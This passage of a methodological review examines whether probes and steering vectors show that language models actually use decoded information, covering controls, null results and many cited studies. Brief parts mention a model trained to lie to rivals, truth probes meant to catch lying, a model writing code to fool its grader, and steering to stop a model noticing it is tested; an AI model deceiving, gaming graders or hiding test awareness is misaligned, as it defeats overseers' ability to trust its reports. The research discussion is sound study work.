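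The null is still weaker than it looks. A positive control was meant to show that the method could change something in this model. Walsh and Barkett steered Gemma while asking it to classify scenarios as realized or paper, and the share of "realized" answers shifted. But the model's accuracy stayed near chance, it was strongly biased towards answering "paper", and the prompt contained a duplicated instruction. They call the control's support weak, and want to rerun it with a corrected prompt and the direction built only from the training pairs.

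A better control was possible in the same model. Wu, Wang and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B towards calling a different software tool, such as a web search instead of a weather service, in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026). They too added a difference of means at the last token of the prompt, and in their main experiment they did so at the last layer. The model switched to the chosen tool in 56% of 210 held-out pairs, while random directions of the same length switched at most three pairs at any layer they tested. This kind of steering can work in Gemma 3 4B, although choosing a tool is quite different from choosing a wager.

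Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering is unlikely to explain their null result, because the negative strengths should then at least have moved the answers in the opposite direction. This doesn't follow. When Wu and colleagues gradually increased the steering strength, the activations changed smoothly but the tool call flipped at a single point. If wagers behave the same way, steering too weak to reach that point would leave the answer unchanged in both directions, which is what Walsh and Barkett observed.

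The direction may also have been a poor choice for changing bets. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared several directions in Gemma-2-9B. One built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" barely affected the model's choices between gambles. Another, built by using 3,000 of the model's own choices to find activations that predicted its preferences, made the model more or less willing to take risks. Lee and colleagues also changed wagers with a direction built from the difference between rounds with high bets and rounds with low bets. Walsh and Barkett's direction came from the wording of the prompts, like the one built from "danger" and "safety".

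These results show that failing to move bets by steering along one direction is weak evidence that bets can't be moved. They don't show that Gemma uses the realization distinction. Walsh and Barkett's preferred explanation is that the model represents whether an outcome is settled, but that this representation isn't connected to the process that produces the numbers. This is plausible, and if it is right, steering should change how the model classifies scenarios but not how much it wagers. The positive control could have tested this prediction but was too flawed, so for now the explanation is post hoc.

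### Turning the sweep into a test

Walsh and Barkett propose repeating the steering at layers 14 to 22, at all token positions and at several layers at once, to test whether the null result is specific to their settings. This is sensible, but its value depends on what they decide beforehand.

With nine layers, two choices of token position, five strengths and two outputs, there would be 180 tests, of which about nine would be significant by chance. Steering several layers together adds 502 combinations of layers. If they ran all of these and reported the setting with the largest effect, they would be doing a search and would still have to confirm the effect on new prompts.

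To make steering a test, the researchers would first have to decide which result counts as a success. Human behaviour suggests that steering the model towards "realized" should lower its wagers. But the models did not follow the human pattern, so someone could also present higher wagers as a discovery about how models differ from people. If either direction counts, the experiment has twice as many ways to succeed.

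They would also need a reason for their choice of layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes a way to choose them before any steering. The method applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers to see where the right answer already ranks first. For factual concepts in four models, the right answer never ranked first in roughly the first 70–80% of the layers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards such facts had no effect at the middle layer but worked near the end.

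Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so the proposed sweep would stop about 65% of the way through. Wu and colleagues got their best results at the last layer, and Zhu and colleagues also found that gambling choices were easiest to steer close to the output. The sweep may therefore miss the layers where steering is most likely to work. Adding those layers has a drawback, however, because steering just before the output might only make certain digits more likely, without involving anything the model normally does when it decides on a bet. Billa also tested the method mainly on one-token answers, so it may not work for wagers.

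Steering strength also needs a common scale. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses it as a fraction of the activation vector's length, because the same raw number can be a large push in one model or layer and a tiny one in another. Walsh and Barkett could also measure strength against the gap between paired prompts, which would show whether a push is at least as large as the difference the wording makes.

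The positive control should come first. They could build a direction from Gemma's own high and low bets and check that it changes wagers on new prompts. This would also show whether the wagers are already at a limit. Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma-2-2B always chose the risky option in their four test gambles, so no steering vector could make it choose that option more often. None had more than a negligible effect in either direction.

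Finally, they could run random directions of the same length through the whole sweep and compare the real direction's best result with each random one's. Or they could use half the prompts to choose a setting and the other half to test it.

If the sweep finds nothing, a median change of zero won't be enough to show that steering has no meaningful effect. The median would also be zero if wagers rose in 40% of cases and stayed the same in the rest. Walsh and Barkett acknowledge that their steering results lack uncertainty intervals. Stronger evidence of no meaningful effect would require an equivalence test like the one for heart rates, with perhaps 5 CHF as the smallest change in the average wager that matters.

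## What probes find when the model does not use it

Walsh and Barkett's explanation assumes that a model can represent something without using it. Since 2019, researchers have tested this with tasks that they know don't need a particular property, or by deleting the property and seeing what changes. In these tests, probes often find properties that make little or no difference.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

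Testing on held-out data usually reveals when a probe has fitted meaningless labels, but not if the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. They also trained the same probes on a control task, which gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only predict such labels by identifying each word and memorising its category. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that can memorise many words will still do well on the test.

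Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network has the highest accuracy, but it learned random versions of the tasks almost as well as the real ones. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it even did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

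Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's success on the real task is spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. If the label depends only on the word, activations that identify the word also determine the label, so a high control score may reflect the activations more than the probe's ability to memorize. Barez and colleagues therefore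 treat low selectivity as inconclusive.

The control also has to account for shortcuts available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

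### Properties the task never needed

Even if a property is in the activations, the model may have no use for it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One group of models saw only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. Another group trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

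A probe classified tense as past or present, where guessing would be right half the time. For one type of model, its accuracy was 82.8% when the model had trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when the model had trained on ordinary pairs. The results for singular and plural subjects were also close, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% for the same type of model trained on the full data. But the models still picked up some information about tense that they didn't need. With random initial vectors, models trained only on the past tense scored 63.1%, compared with 63.8% for those trained on ordinary pairs.

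The researchers used an artificial task to rule out the possibility that the probed information was useful in some hidden way. The models had to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, at a random later position in half the strings. A probe still detected the *c* well above chance, although it did worse on models with fewer activations, which have less room for irrelevant detail.

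These models were tiny by current standards, and each learned a single task. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property will be useful for some of it. Tense, for example, helps it predict the next verb, even if tense has no effect on how much the model bets. So it is even harder to infer from a probe that a property drives one particular behaviour.

### Deleting a property

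A more direct approach is to remove the property and check whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they let BERT finish predicting the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

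| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

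Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify phrase starts from BERT's representations much better than by guessing, yet deleting that information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy by about a third, far more than deleting random directions did. The procedure can therefore detect an effect, which makes the null result for phrase starts more believable. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's word prediction depended on the property, although six properties are too few to establish much.

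The last row shows why the random control is necessary. BERT has 768 activations per token, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30. Deleting the directions that encode grammatical relations cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but deleting the same number of random directions cut it almost as much. Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important for predicting words therefore rests on a difference of about five percentage points.

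The null result for phrase starts is also limited. Elazar and colleagues deleted the information just before BERT's final step, and they suggest that BERT may have used it earlier. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.5%. So BERT may use phrase starts slightly when it has to predict a hidden word.

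### Precedents in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into similar problems earlier. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found brain activity related to the task.

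A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, so testing each one separately is almost certain to produce false positives. A search through steering settings has much the same problem. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that the salmon's active regions disappeared when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

Decoding can find a real signal that the brain may not use, and correcting for multiple tests does not solve this problem. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) could decode the category of what people were looking at from two visual areas: retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, which responds to the shapes of objects. The pattern was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake,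 but only in the lateral occipital complex. Williams and colleagues inferred that the brain uses some decodable patterns and not others when it performs a task.

A later review, *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, describes this as the difference between information that an experimenter can receive and information that the rest of the brain receives. Comparing correct and incorrect trials gives only correlational evidence, though, because attention might strengthen the pattern and improve the answer without either causing the other. It is still an easy first check, and Walsh and Barkett made a similar comparison for wagers using paired prompts.

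### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT with random weights. Several patterns in the activations correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The researchers concede that a correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon. They are more concerned about results that easily beat chance but don't beat a random network. This can happen because even an untrained network's activations preserve information about the text. They therefore propose comparing a trained network with a randomised copy of itself. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

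Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. These are small networks that rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature based on the text that activates it, then check whether a language model can use the description to recognise which words in new text activate the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from randomised copies scored about as well as features from the trained originals. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred. Consistent word vectors are apparently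 enough to produce features that a language model can describe.

In later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. A feature that is active for the word "rain" is therefore unremarkable, but one that is active for any description of bad weather would be harder to find in a random network. Random networks also do worse in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

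### The same gap in larger models

*Decodable but Not Actionable* gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked them to name the relation between two shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent", from eight options. It measured success by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. Guessing would score 0.125. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, but the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34.

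The probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models had to answer without any, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show that the models have information they can't express. After training on 400 labelled examples, three of the models improved to between 0.64 and 0.70, while probes trained on the same examples scored about 0.62. Training therefore closed most of the gap, although it may have taught the models new information rather than helping them express what they already had.

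In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Across 17 models, a linear probe could classify the instructions at every layer as safety, persona, formatting or another type. Usama and Chang also compared each layer's activations with and without the system prompt, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Persona prompts, such as an instruction to act as a Shakespearean actor, lowered the score below 0.95 in 50.3% of layers. Safety prompts did so in 7.3% of layers, only slightly more than the 4.9% for minimal instructions.

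Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this explains why users can get around them easily. The evidence for this is weak. Their 100 test questions covered general topics such as facts, reasoning and creative writing, so there was little reason for a safety instruction to change the answers. They also prove that the similarity score is insensitive to small changes, but a small change in the right direction can have a large effect on behaviour. A better test would use requests that the model should refuse.

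### Probes that measure something else

Truth probes, which researchers hope to use to catch models that lie, may not measure truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. A version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to rivals every time seemed to stop representing the truth when it lied. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

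This can happen because the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always identical in conversations with allies, so training labels from those conversations don't determine which of the two the probe will track. With rivals the two are always opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will get the truth backwards. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, its AUROC on the same activations was 1.000. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, but the true value was clearly still decodable. Jayabahu acknowledges that the probe may have decoded only a copy of the value in the prompt.

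Retraining a probe for every condition can also create apparent differences between conditions. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions on Llama-3.1-8B. With a new probe for each version, the AUROC for rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some instructions made the model represent the truth very differently. A fixed probe, trained once on another version, never scored below 0.875. It scored 0.986 on the version where the new probe scored 0.080, and both probes were perfect on conversations with allies. A researcher trying to explain a null result could easily mistake this variation for a real finding.

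Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features that contribute most to the probe may not be the ones that affect the output most. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe into features in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, though this was far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

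Removing features from the overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many Tiwari and colleagues removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, which was still more than the 1% flipped by removing random features. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between the overlap and the probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The overlap also had an advantage because they had selected its features partly for their influence on the answer.

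Attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step, are a harder case. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Switching them off made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of this effect. Task information could also be decoded from the selected heads. These results might suggest that the heads carry an instruction such as "add", but they do not establish it.

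Quirke tested this by copying the leading head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times more likely. Copying them from another subtraction prompt made the same answer 3.8 times more likely, so the activations were evidently carrying something broader than the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head transferred its computation cleanly in any of them.

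### Predicting behaviour from activations

If an interpretability tool shows why a model behaves as it does, it should help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), using a system called CHIVE. It searches a model's answers for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and collects 30 new answers to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

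The researchers then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools for reading the first model's activations: a sparse autoencoder or either of two tools that described the activations in words. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

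The tools sometimes helped. In the coding case, the output of one tool indicated that Gemma was probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed towards the misleading names. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript generally showed these already. It almost never described how the feature caused the behaviour, which the predictor needed to know.

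Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools are useful. Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, whereas Anthropic also uses the tools on more complicated ones, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. These more complicated behaviours might have clearer internal representations. But the researchers don't find the result encouraging and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

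### Controls for a probe

The geometry study ran several of the controls that a probe needs. Besides the relation between two shapes, it tested whether a probe could tell if a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
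| Linear classifier on the sketch's raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Best classifier on the sketch's raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe on a random network | 0.531 | 0.681 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.717 | 0.728 |

A text-only baseline predicts the property from the prompt without using the language model. This helps researchers avoid crediting the model with information that the prompt already contains. Here the best text-only classifier did nearly as well as the probe on both tasks, so the information was already in the prompt. The linear text-only classifier did much worse, which suggests that Llama's processing made the information easier to extract.

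Probing a random network with the same architecture helps researchers avoid crediting training with what the architecture does anyway. For the whole sketch, the probe scored 0.681 on the random network and 0.728 on the trained one, so training added little. Training added considerably more for the relation between two shapes.

Training a probe on shuffled labels is a way to detect whether it can fit anything and whether data has leaked between the training and test sets. In the geometry study, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.12 on the relations, no better than guessing. But ordinary shuffling would have missed the memorisation that Hewitt and Liang found, because it gives the same word different labels in different places. If names or templates recur across a set of gambling prompts, a better control would give each one the same random label every time it appears.

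A positive control guards against the opposite error, concluding that a property is absent or unused when the method couldn't have detected it. Parts of speech served this purpose for Elazar and colleagues. The control should resemble the real case as closely as possible. Quirke's method could transfer internal states known to make a model perform a task, but only into prompts that didn't already specify a task. In the real test, the prompt specified a different computation, which the transferred state had to override. Quirke trained three small models to check whether the method worked in that situation, and it worked in one. The failure to transfer addition is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the method had worked in all three.

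A probe can pass the first three controls even if the property has almost no effect on the model's answers. A probe for the relation between two shapes scored 0.72 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.55 on a random network and 0.37 for a linear classifier on the raw numbers. But Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

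## What steering can and cannot show

A model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. Steering can't settle whether it does, because changing the activations directly can change the model's behaviour without showing what normally produces that behaviour.

### Sufficiency, necessity and natural use

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if setting the activation along it to the value seen when the behaviour occurs also produces the behaviour in other contexts. It is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Researchers usually care about natural use, meaning that the model relies on the direction when responding to ordinary prompts. Steering often tests none of these three properties directly, because it can push the activations much further than any prompt does.

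In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. The feature tends to be more active when a question concerns a film, song, city or basketball player that the model knows little about, and steering with it makes the model more likely to decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this steering effect on 400 questions about unfamiliar names, raising the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range on 400 new questions, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2).

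The figures of 1.5 and 46 points aren't directly comparable, because the published steering also altered every later token of the prompt. When Che and Li altered the same single token but pushed the feature to the value that the published steering reaches, the share rose by 12 points. Most of that 12-point rise therefore came from pushing the feature beyond its natural range. Edits within the natural range can have a larger effect in other cases. For example, setting a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to its average value on refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

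Che and Li also worked with matched pairs of questions, one about an unfamiliar name and one about a familiar name. To test sufficiency, they copied the value from the unfamiliar question into the familiar one (installation). To test use, they did the reverse (removal). They divided each effect by the natural difference between the two questions:

installation score = change after installing the value ÷ natural difference

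removal score = change after removing the value ÷ natural difference

In a third test, called rescue, they disrupted an earlier layer, restored the direction later on, and measured how much of the lost behaviour came back. A score of 1 on any test means the full effect.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
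| Direction for unfamiliar names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Published feature for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |

The grammar features, which help a small model choose between "is" and "are", do well on all three tests, so the tests can be passed. In Llama, the direction for unfamiliar names is nearly sufficient to make the model decline, but the model declines almost as often without it. In Gemma, the pattern is roughly the opposite. The published feature does poorly on both tests, even though steering it has a strong effect.

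A low removal score doesn't prove that the model ignores a direction, because other components may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. For example, setting the refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45.

These scores can't measure anything after a null behavioural result. If a model bets the same amount in rain and sun, there is no difference for installation to reproduce or removal to eliminate. Che and Li calculate the scores only when the natural difference is clearly not zero, because otherwise they would be dividing by roughly zero. Steering can still show that the bets can be influenced, which may be all someone needs if, for instance, they want to stop a model from noticing that it is in a test.

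### Waking a dormant pathway

Even copying a value from a real prompt can put a model into a state that no prompt produces. Suppose again that a model has two activations, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* is 2 in every rain story and 0 in every sun story, but the later layers ignore it and calculate the bet as 10 + 5*y*. Because *y* is 0 in every story, the model always bets 10.

The diagonal direction gives *x* and *y* equal weight, so a rain story at (2, 0) is as far along it as the point (1, 1). Copying the rain story's position along the diagonal into a sun story therefore moves the sun story from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the bet rises from 10 to 15. The diagonal decodes the weather perfectly and the copied value came from a real story, yet the weather has no effect on the model's bets.

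Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. The intervention works through a normally dormant pathway, which is *y* in the example. When they copied only the part of the direction that later layers respond to, the effect disappeared. It would disappear in the example too, because *y* is 0 in both stories. Their analysis suggests that many MLP layers contain such directions. Che and Li report that Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where researchers often steer, less prone to the problem.

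*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the examples found in practice to the methods of training and evaluation. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the label is harder to defend in some cases. Much of this disagreement is about how to describe an intervention that reproduces something the model really does. After a null result there may be no such behaviour, so the betting example remains a problem whichever side is right.

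### Effects that vary or reverse

Steering can also have a positive average effect but do nothing, or the opposite of what the researcher intended, on some questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined this in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

Braun looked for geometric signs of reliable steering. Each pair of training examples gives a difference between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so one vector's success is poor evidence that it is the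 model's own representation of the behaviour.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie. The size of the gap between positive and negative activations had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). This seems to contradict Braun on separation, but Bas and Novak used the raw size of the gap, whereas Braun's measure also depends on how much the two groups overlap. They also scored open-ended answers instead of choices between two options. With only 50 behaviours, their data are compatible with any correlation between about −0.32 and 0.24, so they don't rule out a weak relationship.

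In most cases, increasing the steering strength made the intended trait stronger at first and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to prompts that simply asked for the behaviour. A model damaged in this way may change its answers to all sorts of questions, so a researcher who scores only one output could mistake the damage for control over the intended trait.

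Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found inverted directions, which detect a concept well but suppress it when added. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers. They picked out three inverted directions for each of 15 combinations of model and concept, but chose the strongest cases, so these don't show how common inversion is. However, when they reversed the sign wherever a separate measurement suggested an inversion, a standard steering method improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

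Because steering may have the opposite of its intended effect, researchers have another reason after a null result to count an effect in either direction as a success. Torop and colleagues guarded against this by choosing steering directions on one set of questions and measuring their effects on another.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which come from comparing prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, with prompts that contain none. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and tried to read the correct answers from the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which Billa used to choose layers for steering. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked although the logit lens rarely recovered the answer at any layer. A more flexible probe recovered it in five of those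 ten.

Billa found that the logit lens predicts quite well where steering will succeed. Nadaf's function vectors, however, worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The two results are compatible, because Billa steered towards particular answers, whereas a function vector seems to carry something more like the instruction "give the opposite". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between sparse-autoencoder features that respond to a concept in the input and features that influence the output. Few features did both, and selecting features by their influence on the output nearly tripled steering scores.

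### Effective but not specific

A direction that makes a model more generous may not represent generosity. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors represent their intended concepts, using 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Shukla broke the vectors down into sparse-autoencoder features and checked whether the 20 most prominent ones included those for the intended concept. Across four steering methods and five layers, the recovery rate was never above 0.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

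This test relies on the autoencoder having suitable features. Autoencoder features can look meaningful even in random networks, so they may partly explain the result. The result is still a reason not to name a direction after its effect.

Comparing a direction with other meaningful directions avoids the autoencoder. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this comparison using edits of equal size. In Llama, the function vector for the target task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.54, but three comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18, so if it had been the sole control, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the task.

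### Scrambling the labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) began with a clear behavioural effect. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When they had to explain their answers, the models seldom mentioned the expert. Three of the four models eventually tested did so in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%.

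Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation uses the cue without the explanation mentioning it, or whether the model just constructs a justification from the answer. The cue had a large effect on the answers but very little visible effect on the explanations, which were the subject of the question, so the study is a good test of what internal evidence can add. Eftekharizadeh tried three methods, each with its own control.

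The small group of model components ranked as most influential on the explanation had only 1.85 times the influence of randomly chosen components of the same kind, short of the ratio of 2 that the study required. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changed the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Activations from a prompt with a different cue changed it by almost as much, 0.189. After Eftekharizadeh corrected a misalignment between the prompts, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was indistinguishable from zero.

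In the main test, Eftekharizadeh estimated, for each pair of options, the direction in which the activations change when the cue names one instead of the other. These estimates explained 94% to 97% of the variation (R²) on held-out questions, so the cue was highly decodable. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the direction from the activations or set it to the value it would have had under the other cue. If the model used this information in its explanation, the next-word probabilities should have moved towards those produced by the other cue.

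In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the value had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue. The largest effect was 0.28%, when Eftekharizadeh erased the direction in Llama-3.2-3B. This was tiny, but in all three repetitions it clearly exceeded the effect of a random direction with the same statistical profile as the model's activations, and many steering studies would have stopped at that comparison.

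Eftekharizadeh also repeated the fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which options the cues had named. The resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. The test required 95% confidence that this share was below half, so the real direction failed. A difference in edit size doesn't explain the result, because erasing the scrambled direction removed about as much from the activations as erasing the real one.

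The scrambled control is stricter than the random one, but failing it is harder to interpret. A scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of the same differences between cues. With at most seven options, nearly all of the variation in those differences lies in a space of six dimensions or fewer. The scrambled direction probably lies mostly in that space too, so erasing it may remove some real information about the cue. A failure therefore suggests that the effect isn't specific to the two options in question, but it doesn't suggest that the cue is irrelevant. Eftekharizadeh calls the control a stress test and concludes only that use of the cue is "not established". The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty, because Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, and the explanation might depend on the cue at another layer.

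A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, was the only one to pass. The cue shifted its answers by just 29.7 points, although the direction was almost as easy to recover as in the 3B model. Erasing the direction seemed to work on an earlier set of questions but had no effect on the test set. Replacing the direction's value moved the probabilities 0.047% as much as changing the cue did, and this shift was clearly larger than that from either control in every repetition.

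But the edits differed in size. Every direction had a length of 1, but replacing a value changes the activations by the gap between the old value and the new one. This gap was about three times as large for the real direction as for the scrambled one, and about twelve times as large as for the random one, so the real direction's larger effect may simply reflect the larger edit. Changing the cue also altered both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass alongside both problems and left the criteria unchanged.

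### Knowing where to intervene

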